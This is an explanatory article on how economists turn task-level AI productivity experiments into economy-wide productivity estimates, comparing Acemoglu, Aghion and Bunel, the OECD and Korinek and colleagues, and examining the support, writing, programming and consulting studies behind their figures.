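# From AI productivity experiments to economy-wide productivity estimates

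## How a gain on one task becomes an estimate for the whole economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises an economy's productivity if the same people and equipment produce more with it than without it. To project this effect over the coming decade, economists mostly start from small studies. They take the gain that researchers measured when a group of workers, such as customer-support agents, did a task with AI, and multiply it by the share of all work on which AI could bring a similar gain. Daron Acemoglu (2025) set out what has become the standard version of this calculation in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and obtained about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the formula from an early draft of Acemoglu's paper with different numbers and obtained 0.68 points. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025)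 found a similar spread across recent predictions, from 0.1 points a year to about 1.

These papers use mostly the same few experiments, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the other numbers they use.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. It rises when the same hours of work and the same buildings, machines and software produce more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because TFP rises or because each worker has more capital to work with, so the same technology produces different growth figures for the two measures. If firms invest until their capital has grown in proportion to output, labour productivity rises by the TFP gain divided by the labour share, which is the share of value added that workers receive. With a labour share of 60%, a 3% gain in TFP then means a 5% gain in labour productivity.

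A task is a unit of work within a job, such as answering a support ticket or drafting a report. A task is exposed if raters judge that AI could do it or speed it up substantially, whether or not anyone uses AI for it yet.

### Hulten's theorem

The step from tasks to the economy rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Treat the economy as a long list of tasks. Task i has output yᵢ and price pᵢ, and GDP is the price-weighted sum of the outputs:

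Y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + pₙyₙ

Suppose AI makes task i slightly more productive, so that the workers and machines already on it produce a proportion aᵢ more. Total labour and capital stay fixed, and we value output at the old prices, as statisticians do when they compute real growth. The extra output of task i is then worth pᵢyᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is the task's old price and yᵢ is its old output.

Workers and machines may also move between tasks in response. But in a competitive economy that allocates them efficiently, the last hour of work is worth the same in every task, namely the hourly wage. An hour that moves from drafting letters to answering calls costs one wage's worth of letters and adds one wage's worth of calls. Capital behaves in the same way, so for small changes these moves cancel out and only the direct effects remain:

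ΔY ≈ p₁y₁a₁ + p₂y₂a₂ + … + pₙyₙaₙ

Dividing both sides by Y turns each pᵢyᵢ into sᵢ, the task's share of GDP. Since the economy uses no more labour or capital than before, the whole rise in output is a rise in TFP:

TFP gain ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

If a task makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 10% more productive, TFP rises by 0.5%. The increase depends only on these two numbers, not on who does the task or how its output feeds into the rest of the economy.

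The derivation assumes small changes, competitive markets and an efficient allocation of labour and capital. A large gain changes the weights, because the improved task becomes cheaper and its share of GDP shrinks unless customers buy proportionally more of it. If firms price well above cost, or workers cannot move to where their work is most valuable, the effects of moving labour and capital between tasks no longer cancel out, and the true effect can be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

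### Acemoglu's calculation

Nobody has measured the gain from AI on every task in the economy. Acemoglu's solution is to sort tasks into those that AI will affect and those it will not, and to apply one average saving to the whole of the first group. For small changes a productivity gain and a fall in unit cost are the same thing, so the formula can run on costs:

TFP gain = share of work exposed × share of that work on which AI pays × saving in labour cost × labour share

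With Acemoglu's numbers, for ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The first two factors give the weight in Hulten's formula, which is the 4.6% of GDP that AI affects. The last two give the cost saving on affected tasks, which is 14.4%, because AI cuts their labour cost by 27% and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost. Multiplying the weight by the saving gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 points a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts TFP growth without AI at 1% a year, in line with the postwar record. At that rate, Acemoglu's ten-year gain equals about eight months of ordinary growth. Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

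The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could significantly reduce the time each task in US occupations takes. The 27% is the average of two experiments, one on customer support and one on professional writing. The labour share has changed between versions of the paper. The April 2024 draft gave a gain of 0.71%, which the formula yields with a labour share of 57% and everything else unchanged. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced that draft's abstract in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

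The 23% has the weakest connection to its use here. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, or software that interprets images. They picked out 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products for damage, from a US government catalogue of occupations, and surveyed people who knew the jobs about the accuracy each task requires. They then estimated what a firm would pay to build, retrain and run a system of that accuracy over five years, and compared this with the wages the system would save. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system costs. They concluded that, across the whole economy, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 23% of the pay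 that goes to vision tasks.

That figure holds "at today's costs", meaning those of early 2024, but Acemoglu applies it to a whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the cost of AI will not fall for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues also considered only systems that could completely take over a task from a worker, and left tools that merely assist workers to other research. The experiments behind the 27%, however, measured people working with an AI assistant. Acemoglu's formula therefore multiplies the share of work where replacing workers with AI is cost-effective by the saving from AI assistance.

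Whether findings about computer vision also apply to language models is disputed. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the two technologies are similar enough to have similar economic effects, and that the expense comes from fitting a system to each business. It reports that 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate, but that the cost of custom work leaves only 23% that are also cost-effective. However, many people use language models as a shared service with no custom work, so the developer spreads the fixed cost over a vast number of customers. A system that is too expensive for one bakery could be cost-effective if every bakery in the country rents it.

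*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. The researchers found that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. If all firms that perform a task use the same system, that percentage "rises sharply". Customers mostly do share language models, so 23% looks too low as a ten-year figure for those models, though neither team estimated the right figure.

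### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and Acemoglu's draft labour share of 57%, and went back to the literature for the rest. Their baseline is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years

which is 0.68 points a year. The table sets the inputs side by side. Its last column gives the ten-year result if Acemoglu had adopted that one number from Aghion and Bunel and kept his other three.

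| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that work on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's. The saving per task, the only input that comes from experiments on workers, accounts for a factor of 1.5. The two inputs that determine how much work AI affects account for a factor of 6.5, since together they put that share at 4.6% of GDP for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 27% saving per task, they would still have estimated a gain of 4.6% over the decade, seven times his result. Better experiments on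 individual tasks would therefore narrow the gap only a little, although any error in the measured saving changes both estimates proportionally.

The exposure estimates that Aghion and Bunel reviewed fall into two groups. Studies that rate tasks one by one give figures close to Acemoglu's, with 19.9% in Eloundou and colleagues and 18.5% for advanced economies in Gmyrek and colleagues. Pizzinelli and colleagues looked instead at the abilities that occupations require, and estimated around 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel used the 60% as their baseline. They acknowledge that it is a share of tasks, while the formula calls for a share of GDP, and they assume that the difference is small. A larger problem is that a broad definition of exposure presumably includes many tasks on which AI helps only slightly, but the formula applies the same 40% saving to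 every exposed task where using AI is profitable. Results for support agents and writers, whose work AI plainly suits, provide little evidence about the saving on tasks that barely count as exposed.

Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case on the second input, the 23% share. Svanberg and colleagues had projected how that share would grow if AI systems became 10%, 20% or 50% cheaper each year. Aghion and Bunel observed that computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and so took from these projections a share of roughly 50% after ten years. At the fastest rate of decline, the share would reach about 80%, which they treated as an upper bound because doubling chip performance does not halve the cost of running a system. Replacing 23% with 50% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs gives a gain of 1.4% over ten years. This is still small, but it is probably a fairer version of the cautious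 estimate than the published one.

When Aghion and Bunel combine the lowest values they consider plausible, they get 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu's estimate. The highest values give 1.24. They also tried a method that uses no task studies, asking how much growth would rise if AI had the same effect as earlier technologies. Matching the effect of electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, and matching the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s would add 0.8. If capital keeps pace with output, 0.68 points of TFP correspond to about 1.2 points of labour productivity, which lies between these two figures. But the comparison assumes that AI will affect growth as much as those technologies did, which is the point in question.

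### Estimates from the OECD and the Anthropic Institute

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), apply Acemoglu's method industry by industry, then combine the results in a model of the whole economy, in which a productivity gain in one industry also lowers costs for the industries that buy from it. Their estimates have risen over time. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) put the gain for the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year over ten years. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), raised this to roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A conference version of their next paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief), gave 0.3 to 0.9. The published article, *Aggregate Productivity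 Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), gives up to 0.9 for an economy of 65 US industries.

Other figures from the same group are easy to confuse because they measure different things. The 2024 paper also estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year, which is the TFP range divided by a labour share of roughly two-thirds. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* gives 0.4 to 1.3 points, also for labour productivity, in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues' *AI meets trade* gives a central range of 0.1 to 0.95 points for real income per head, and this range describes differences between countries.

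The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief assume a gain of 30% per task, as they explain in the *Supplemental Appendix* to the 2026 article. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but their top estimate is more than ten times his. Here too, the difference must come almost entirely from how much work they assume AI reaches and how they get from that to a total.

Korinek and colleagues wrote the most recent of these studies, which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published in September 2026. They offer three scenarios for the start of 2030, attach no probabilities to them and call none of them a forecast. Their model contains a version of the same formula:

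TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks affected × share of those tasks' instances done with AI × gain per instance

An instance is one performance of a task, such as the review of a single contract. The formula expresses the gain as a fall in the logarithm of unit cost, which behaves like a percentage when it is small: 0.30 means 35% more output from the same input, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much. With a labour share of 0.60, the scenarios work out as follows:

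- Modest: 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.007
- Substantial: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032
- Extreme: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144

The full model drops the assumption of small changes and adds a minor effect of AI on research. In it, TFP is 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% above the path without AI in the three scenarios. Hulten's shortcut is nearly exact in the first two. In the extreme scenario it would give about 15.5%, an error of two points, which is still small compared with the spread across the scenarios.

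| Estimate | Period | Extra TFP growth, points a year | TFP gain over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | ten years | 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, baseline | ten years | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| OECD, 2024 | ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 | about 2.5% to 6% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | ten years | up to 0.9 | up to about 9% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2024 to 2030 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
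| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2024 to 2030 | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2024 to 2030 | 2.2 | 13.4% |

Korinek and colleagues' annual figures are six-year averages, and most of the gain comes late. In the last twelve months before 2030, TFP grows by 1.2%, 2.3% and 7.3% in the three scenarios, against 1% without AI. Their GDP figures are higher still, at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% above the path without AI. Unlike TFP, GDP includes the output of the additional capital that firms install as machines take over work from people.

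The modest scenario's inputs and result are close to Acemoglu's, with AI doing 4% of the economy's work, but the gain arrives in six years rather than ten. The extreme scenario has AI doing 30% of all work, the same share as in Aghion and Bunel's baseline, but the gain per task is twice as large. Korinek and colleagues thus go beyond the earlier estimates by supposing that AI becomes much better at the tasks it already helps with, an improvement that no experiment with a 2023 model could have measured.

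All three scenarios use the same estimates for mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks affected by then at 14%, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work. They judged from surveys of US firms that workers were using AI on about 10% of the instances of those tasks. Multiplying these shares gives 1.4% of the economy's work. With their assumed gains per instance, the formula gives a TFP gain to date of between 0.25% and 0.4%.

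## The four studies that supply the productivity figure

Acemoglu bases his 27% saving per task on studies of customer-support agents and professional writers, and uses an experiment on programmers as a check. The OECD economists draw on those three studies, one of management consultants, and three others. The four best-known studies differ in their workers, tasks and AI tools, and they report results in different units, so their percentages cannot be averaged directly.

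### Support agents and professional writers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied technical support at a large company that sells business software. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small American businesses by text chat, in sessions of about 40 minutes. From autumn 2020 the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies during the chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. In the 2023 draft, which covers 5,179 agents, access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14%. In the journal version, which covers 5,172 agents, the gain was 15%.

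This study was a staggered rollout, in which some agents received the assistant earlier than others, although economists sometimes describe it as a randomised trial, and the OECD economists' table of evidence labels it as one. Two trainers ran small sessions, and managers decided which agents attended and when. The agents they chose were already better than the rest. They resolved 2.0 issues an hour before they had the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never received it resolved 1.7. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would therefore overstate the assistant's effect, putting the gain at 47%.

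To avoid this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents without the assistant, and adjusted for experience. These controls reduced the estimate from 0.47 extra issues an hour to 0.30, or 15.2% (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 19%). The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. To check whether the managers' choices had biased the result, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date when the assistant first reached the agent's team, and the gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour. Favouritism towards strong agents therefore probably does not explain the result, but the size of the gain is less certain than the interval suggests. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared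 the treated agents with all other agents who lacked the assistant.

Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. On average, neither the share of issues resolved nor customer satisfaction changed much. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

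The writing study, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, was a randomised experiment. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including managers, marketers, grant writers and data analysts. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a short report. Between the two, the researchers asked a random half to sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and told them they could use it for the second task, which four in five did. The control group took 27 minutes on average, and access to ChatGPT cut this by about 40%. The OECD economists' standard error for this figure implies an interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

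Professionals from the same occupations, who did not know which writers had ChatGPT, graded the work from 1 to 7. Average grades rose from 3.8 to 4.5, which Noy and Zhang report as an 18% improvement in quality. People with low grades on the first task improved most, while people with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes.

Between 10% and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT anyway, so the 40% understates the effect of using it. In the treatment group, a third reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. The experiment therefore mostly measured the time people save by submitting a chatbot's draft, on tasks that required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company.

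### Programmers and consultants

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests, and faster work earned higher pay.

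Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a time saving of 55.8%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. The researchers did not assess code quality beyond the twelve tests. Less experienced programmers appeared to gain more, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

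The consulting experiment is the largest of the three randomised ones, and the only one that deliberately included a task unsuited to the AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One part of the experiment had 18 tasks that the model could do well, in areas such as product ideas and marketing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and scored about 40% higher for quality. Those who had scored below average on an initial test improved by 43% on their own earlier scores, and those above average by 17%.

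For the other part, the researchers and senior consultants designed a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The journal abstract gives this as "19%", which readers could mistake for a relative fall. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper, lists success rates of 84.5% without AI, and 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The average for the GPT-4 groups is about 19 points lower than the rate without AI, a relative fall of 23%.

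### How Acemoglu combines the studies

Acemoglu treats the results for support agents and writers as savings in labour cost and takes a simple average:

(0.14 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.27

He leaves out the programming study because its task was narrow and Copilot had extensive training on code of that kind, so the result is a poor guide to other occupations. When he adds it back as a robustness check, the average saving rises to 36% and the ten-year TFP gain rises from 0.66% to 0.89%. He ignores changes in quality in both calculations.

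He also chose the equal weights, which give a short online writing task the same influence as months of real customer support and don't reflect how much of the economy's work resembles each task. With his other inputs unchanged, the customer-support figure alone would give a TFP gain of 0.34%, and the writing figure alone 0.98%.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 40% is the reduction in the time a task takes, while the 14% is the increase in tasks completed per hour.

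### Time savings, output gains and log changes

Suppose a report takes 30 minutes, and AI cuts this to 18. The writer has saved 40% of the time. Output has gone from 2 reports an hour to 3.33, which is a gain of 67%. In general, if AI saves a share s of the time, each task takes 1 − s of its original time, so

output gain = 1/(1 − s) − 1

Time savings and output gains are nearly equal for small changes, since a 5% time saving is a 5.3% output gain. The difference grows quickly for larger changes. The programmers' 55.8% time saving is a 126% output gain, and the interval around it, from 21% to 89%, becomes 27% to about 800%.

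A third measure, the log change, lies between the other two. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new output to old output. For a time saving s, it equals −ln(1 − s). For the report it is ln(3.33/2), or 0.51.

In Acemoglu's derivation, Hulten's theorem uses the change in the logarithm of each task's output. The theorem holds for small changes, so a large improvement has to be treated as a series of small ones. If the time for a report falls from 30 minutes to 18 in tiny steps, each step raises output by a small percentage of the level already reached, and these percentages add up to 0.51. The 67% is larger because it compares the whole gain with the writer's original, lower output, while the 40% is smaller because it compares the minutes saved with the original, longer time.

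The choice of measure noticeably affects Acemoglu's result. The table shows his average recalculated with all studies in the same unit and his other inputs unchanged. Only the first row contains his own figures.

| Unit | Support | Writing | Average | TFP gain over ten years | TFP gain with programming added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as Acemoglu has it | 14% | 40% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.89% |
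| Time saving | 12% | 40% | 26% | 0.64% | 0.89% |
| Log change | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.79% | 1.20% |
| Output gain | 14% | 67% | 40% | 0.99% | 1.70% |

The mixed average happens to be almost the same as the average of the time savings. Using log changes raises the estimate by about a fifth, to 0.79%. Using output gains raises it by half, but this overstates the result because it applies a formula for small changes to a large one.

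Even the log figure is exact only if the improved task keeps its share of GDP as it becomes cheaper. If the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, the time saving would be the right measure. Acemoglu assumes a case halfway between these two. People buy more of a task when its price falls, but not enough to keep its share of GDP constant. On that assumption the ten-year gain is about 0.7%, so his published 0.66% is only slightly too low.

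### The OECD table and the treatment of quality

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD deal with the problem of units in their appendix by converting the results of seven studies into output gains. Besides the four above, they include Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's British experiment on writing and reading tasks, and two studies of programmers, one by Cui and colleagues and one by Gambacorta and colleagues.

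| Study | Work | Effect as reported | As an output gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | 15% more output | 15% |
| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | 40% less time | 67% |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Writing and reading | 29% less time | 41% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consulting | 39%, a quality score | 39% |
| Peng and colleagues | Programming | 56% less time | 126% |
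| Cui and colleagues | Programming | 26% more output | 26% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Programming | log change of 0.53 | 70% |
| Average of all seven | | 37% | 55% |
| Average without programming | | 31% | 41% |

The appendix gives 57% as the average of the last column, but the column's seven entries average 55%. Filippucci and colleagues assume 30%, which is close to the average of the unconverted figures when programming is excluded. They call this relatively conservative because the converted figures are higher. However, the log changes of the four studies outside programming average 0.33, so 30% is close to what Hulten's theorem requires and less conservative than it looks.

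Unlike the other entries, the consulting entry measures the quality of the answers. Filippucci and colleagues say so in a note to their table, which lists it as a 39% increase in output. A 39% higher score does not mean 39% more consulting, and the percentage depends on where the scale starts. For example, Noy and Zhang's graders used a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rose from 3.80 to 4.53. If they had numbered those seven grades from 0 to 6, the same improvement would be 26% instead of 18% or 19%. To turn a score into output, researchers would need to know how much more a client would pay for the better answer, and neither experiment measured that.

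In this case the substitution distorts the average only slightly. Replacing the quality score with the consultants' 25.1% time saving lowers the unconverted average without programming from 31% to 27%. Replacing it with the 12.2% rise in completed tasks lowers the average to 24%. The 24% figure is probably too low, because nobody could complete more than 18 tasks however fast they worked.

Leaving quality out, as Acemoglu does, avoids assigning it an arbitrary value, but it treats a better report and an unchanged one as the same output. This understates the gain in the writing study, where the work was both faster and better. The omission matters little on average for customer support. The consultants' results could raise or lower the figure, because GPT-4 improved their answers on the 18 suitable tasks and made them worse on the business problem. The OECD table includes only the suitable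 tasks. If a wrong answer to the business problem is worth nothing to a client, GPT-4 reduced the useful output of each attempt by about 23%.

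## Whether the measured gains hold for other tasks, workers and AI models

The 27% saving in Acemoglu's formula comes from studies of support agents and writers who used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He applies it to all the work that AI will affect over ten years. This assumes external validity, meaning that an effect measured in one study holds for other tasks, people, tools and settings. If the average affected task gains half as much as customer support and writing did, his estimate halves.

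### Easy and hard tasks

Researchers measuring how AI helps workers tend to pick tasks that AI can do. An exception was the business problem on which consultants did worse with GPT-4.

Acemoglu tries to correct for this choice of tasks. He calls a task easy to learn if actions lead directly to results and success is easy to measure. In a hard task, the right decision depends heavily on context, and there is no objective measure of success from which a model could learn. MIT Sloan gives the example of diagnosing a persistent cough. Acemoglu puts 73% of exposed tasks in the easy group and assumes that hard tasks gain a quarter as much:

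0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53%

Both figures are speculative, because no experiment has measured the gain on a representative set of hard tasks. But the correction is small whatever gain one assumes for those tasks. Even if AI produced no gain on them, the ten-year estimate would be 0.48%.

The distinction matters more for estimates that count more work as exposed. Aghion and Bunel apply a 40% saving to 60% of all tasks. If, for illustration, a third of those tasks saved the full 40% and the rest saved only 10%, the estimated ten-year gain would fall by half, from 6.8% to 3.4%.

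AI models have also become much better at long tasks since Acemoglu wrote. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, gives METR's figures as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Length alone therefore no longer puts a twelve-hour task out of reach. However, METR's test tasks are cleaner than real work, and progress on messier tasks may be slower. A long programming task with a clear test of success is still easy in Acemoglu's sense. The longer horizons cast doubt on his assumption that the share of hard tasks will stay fixed for ten years, but they don't directly show how much AI helps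 with a case like the cough.

### Novices and experienced workers

In customer support, novices gained most and the best agents hardly gained at all, so the 14% average depends on what share of the company's agents were novices. Suppose novices and experienced agents start with the same output, and an AI assistant raises novices' output by 34% but doesn't change experienced agents' output. For the average gain to be 14%, novices would have to make up 14/34, or 41%, of the agents. In a workforce with 20% novices, the same assistant would raise output by 0.20 × 34%, or about 7%. Using 7% instead of 14% in Acemoglu's average lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain by about an eighth, from 0.66% to just under 0.6%.

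Most studies that compare workers find larger gains for the less skilled. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reviewed 45 papers, 26 of which reported who benefited most. In 16 of these, people with less skill or experience benefited most, and in six the answer depended on the outcome measured. In the other four, high performers gained most or all groups gained about equally.

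Alex Imas describes some clear exceptions in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026). Among Kenyan entrepreneurs with access to a GPT-4 assistant, businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. At Google, more experienced programmers gained more from AI tools. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found signs that an assistant can disrupt the work of top-performing customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

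The two-group example is also extreme because it assumes that experienced workers gain nothing. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, but both groups improved a great deal. According to Imas, scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. A workforce of only more educated people would therefore still gain about two-thirds as much as a workforce of only less educated people. Reweighting by skill probably lowers the average gain, but by less than the example suggests.

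### From a test task to everyday programming

Programming offers the best comparison between an artificial task and normal work, because researchers have tested similar tools in both. Freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment wrote a small web server in 56% less time with GitHub Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed randomised trials of Copilot among 4,867 programmers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Programmers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The freelancers' time saving is equivalent to a 126% gain in output, so the gain in ordinary work was about a fifth as large.

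The three companies' results were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cui and colleagues left out another trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after a large layoff. Including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

The 26% is the effect on programmers who adopted Copilot because their company offered it. About a third of those offered it never tried it. To find the effect on users, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the effect of the offer by the extra use it produced. For example, if an offer raises average output by 5% and leads a fifth of programmers to use the tool, those users must have gained 25%. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, the offer raised output by only 4.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 26% is still the better input for Acemoglu's formula, because the formula accounts separately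 for how much work AI affects.

Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons why Copilot helped less than in Peng's experiment. Some coding suits the tool less well. Programmers also spend only part of their time on code, so they may not use all the time they save to write more of it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object to counting pull requests at all, because programmers with AI may split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply that the usual size of a pull request is fairly stable within a company. Reviewers at Microsoft also approved a larger share of pull requests after programmers adopted Copilot, though at Accenture a smaller share of the code compiled successfully.

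Becker and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones could involve AI. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

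Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means about 16% less output per hour. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and knew their code very well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI tools were unreliable, and programmers accepted less than 44% of their suggestions. The tools also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programming in general, and expect that people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code could save a lot of time. Peng's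 web server was a small, self-contained project.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial returned, and 47 new ones joined. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning group (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero (METR, 2026).

These figures probably understate the saving. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks with the largest expected gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to refuse.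 Some participants worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so their recorded times were unreliable.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD tested whether the missing tasks matter. TFD estimated a 6% speedup over all tasks and 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Leaving out such tasks would therefore lower the average. But 12% is still modest, so the true saving can be very large only if the missing tasks gained much more than similar tasks in the trial.

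### Averages over many studies

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, draw on a wider range of tasks and workers than any single experiment. Coupé and Wu converted 1,161 estimates from 41 papers into percentage changes in productivity. Their preferred average, which gives more weight to more precise estimates, is 17%. The average is 22.5% for measures of quantity and 8% for measures of quality, but the difference between the two is not statistically significant. Acemoglu leaves quality out, so 22.5% is the fairer replacement for his 27%. Using 22.5% would lower his estimated ten-year gain to 0.55%, while using 17% would lower it to about 0.4%.

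Any such average is too high if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Imprecise studies would then show larger effects than precise ones, because an imprecise estimate has to be large to look convincing. Coupé and Wu found this pattern. One standard correction reduces their average to 7.4%, while another leaves it at 16.7%. They prefer the second and conclude that publication bias is not a major problem. Their choice follows the usual procedure, but the first correction scores better on the statistical criterion they use to choose between models. The true average could therefore be well below 17%.

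Coupé and Wu also found a stronger statistical association between AI use and productivity in randomised experiments than in other studies, but the percentage gains in experiments were not significantly larger.

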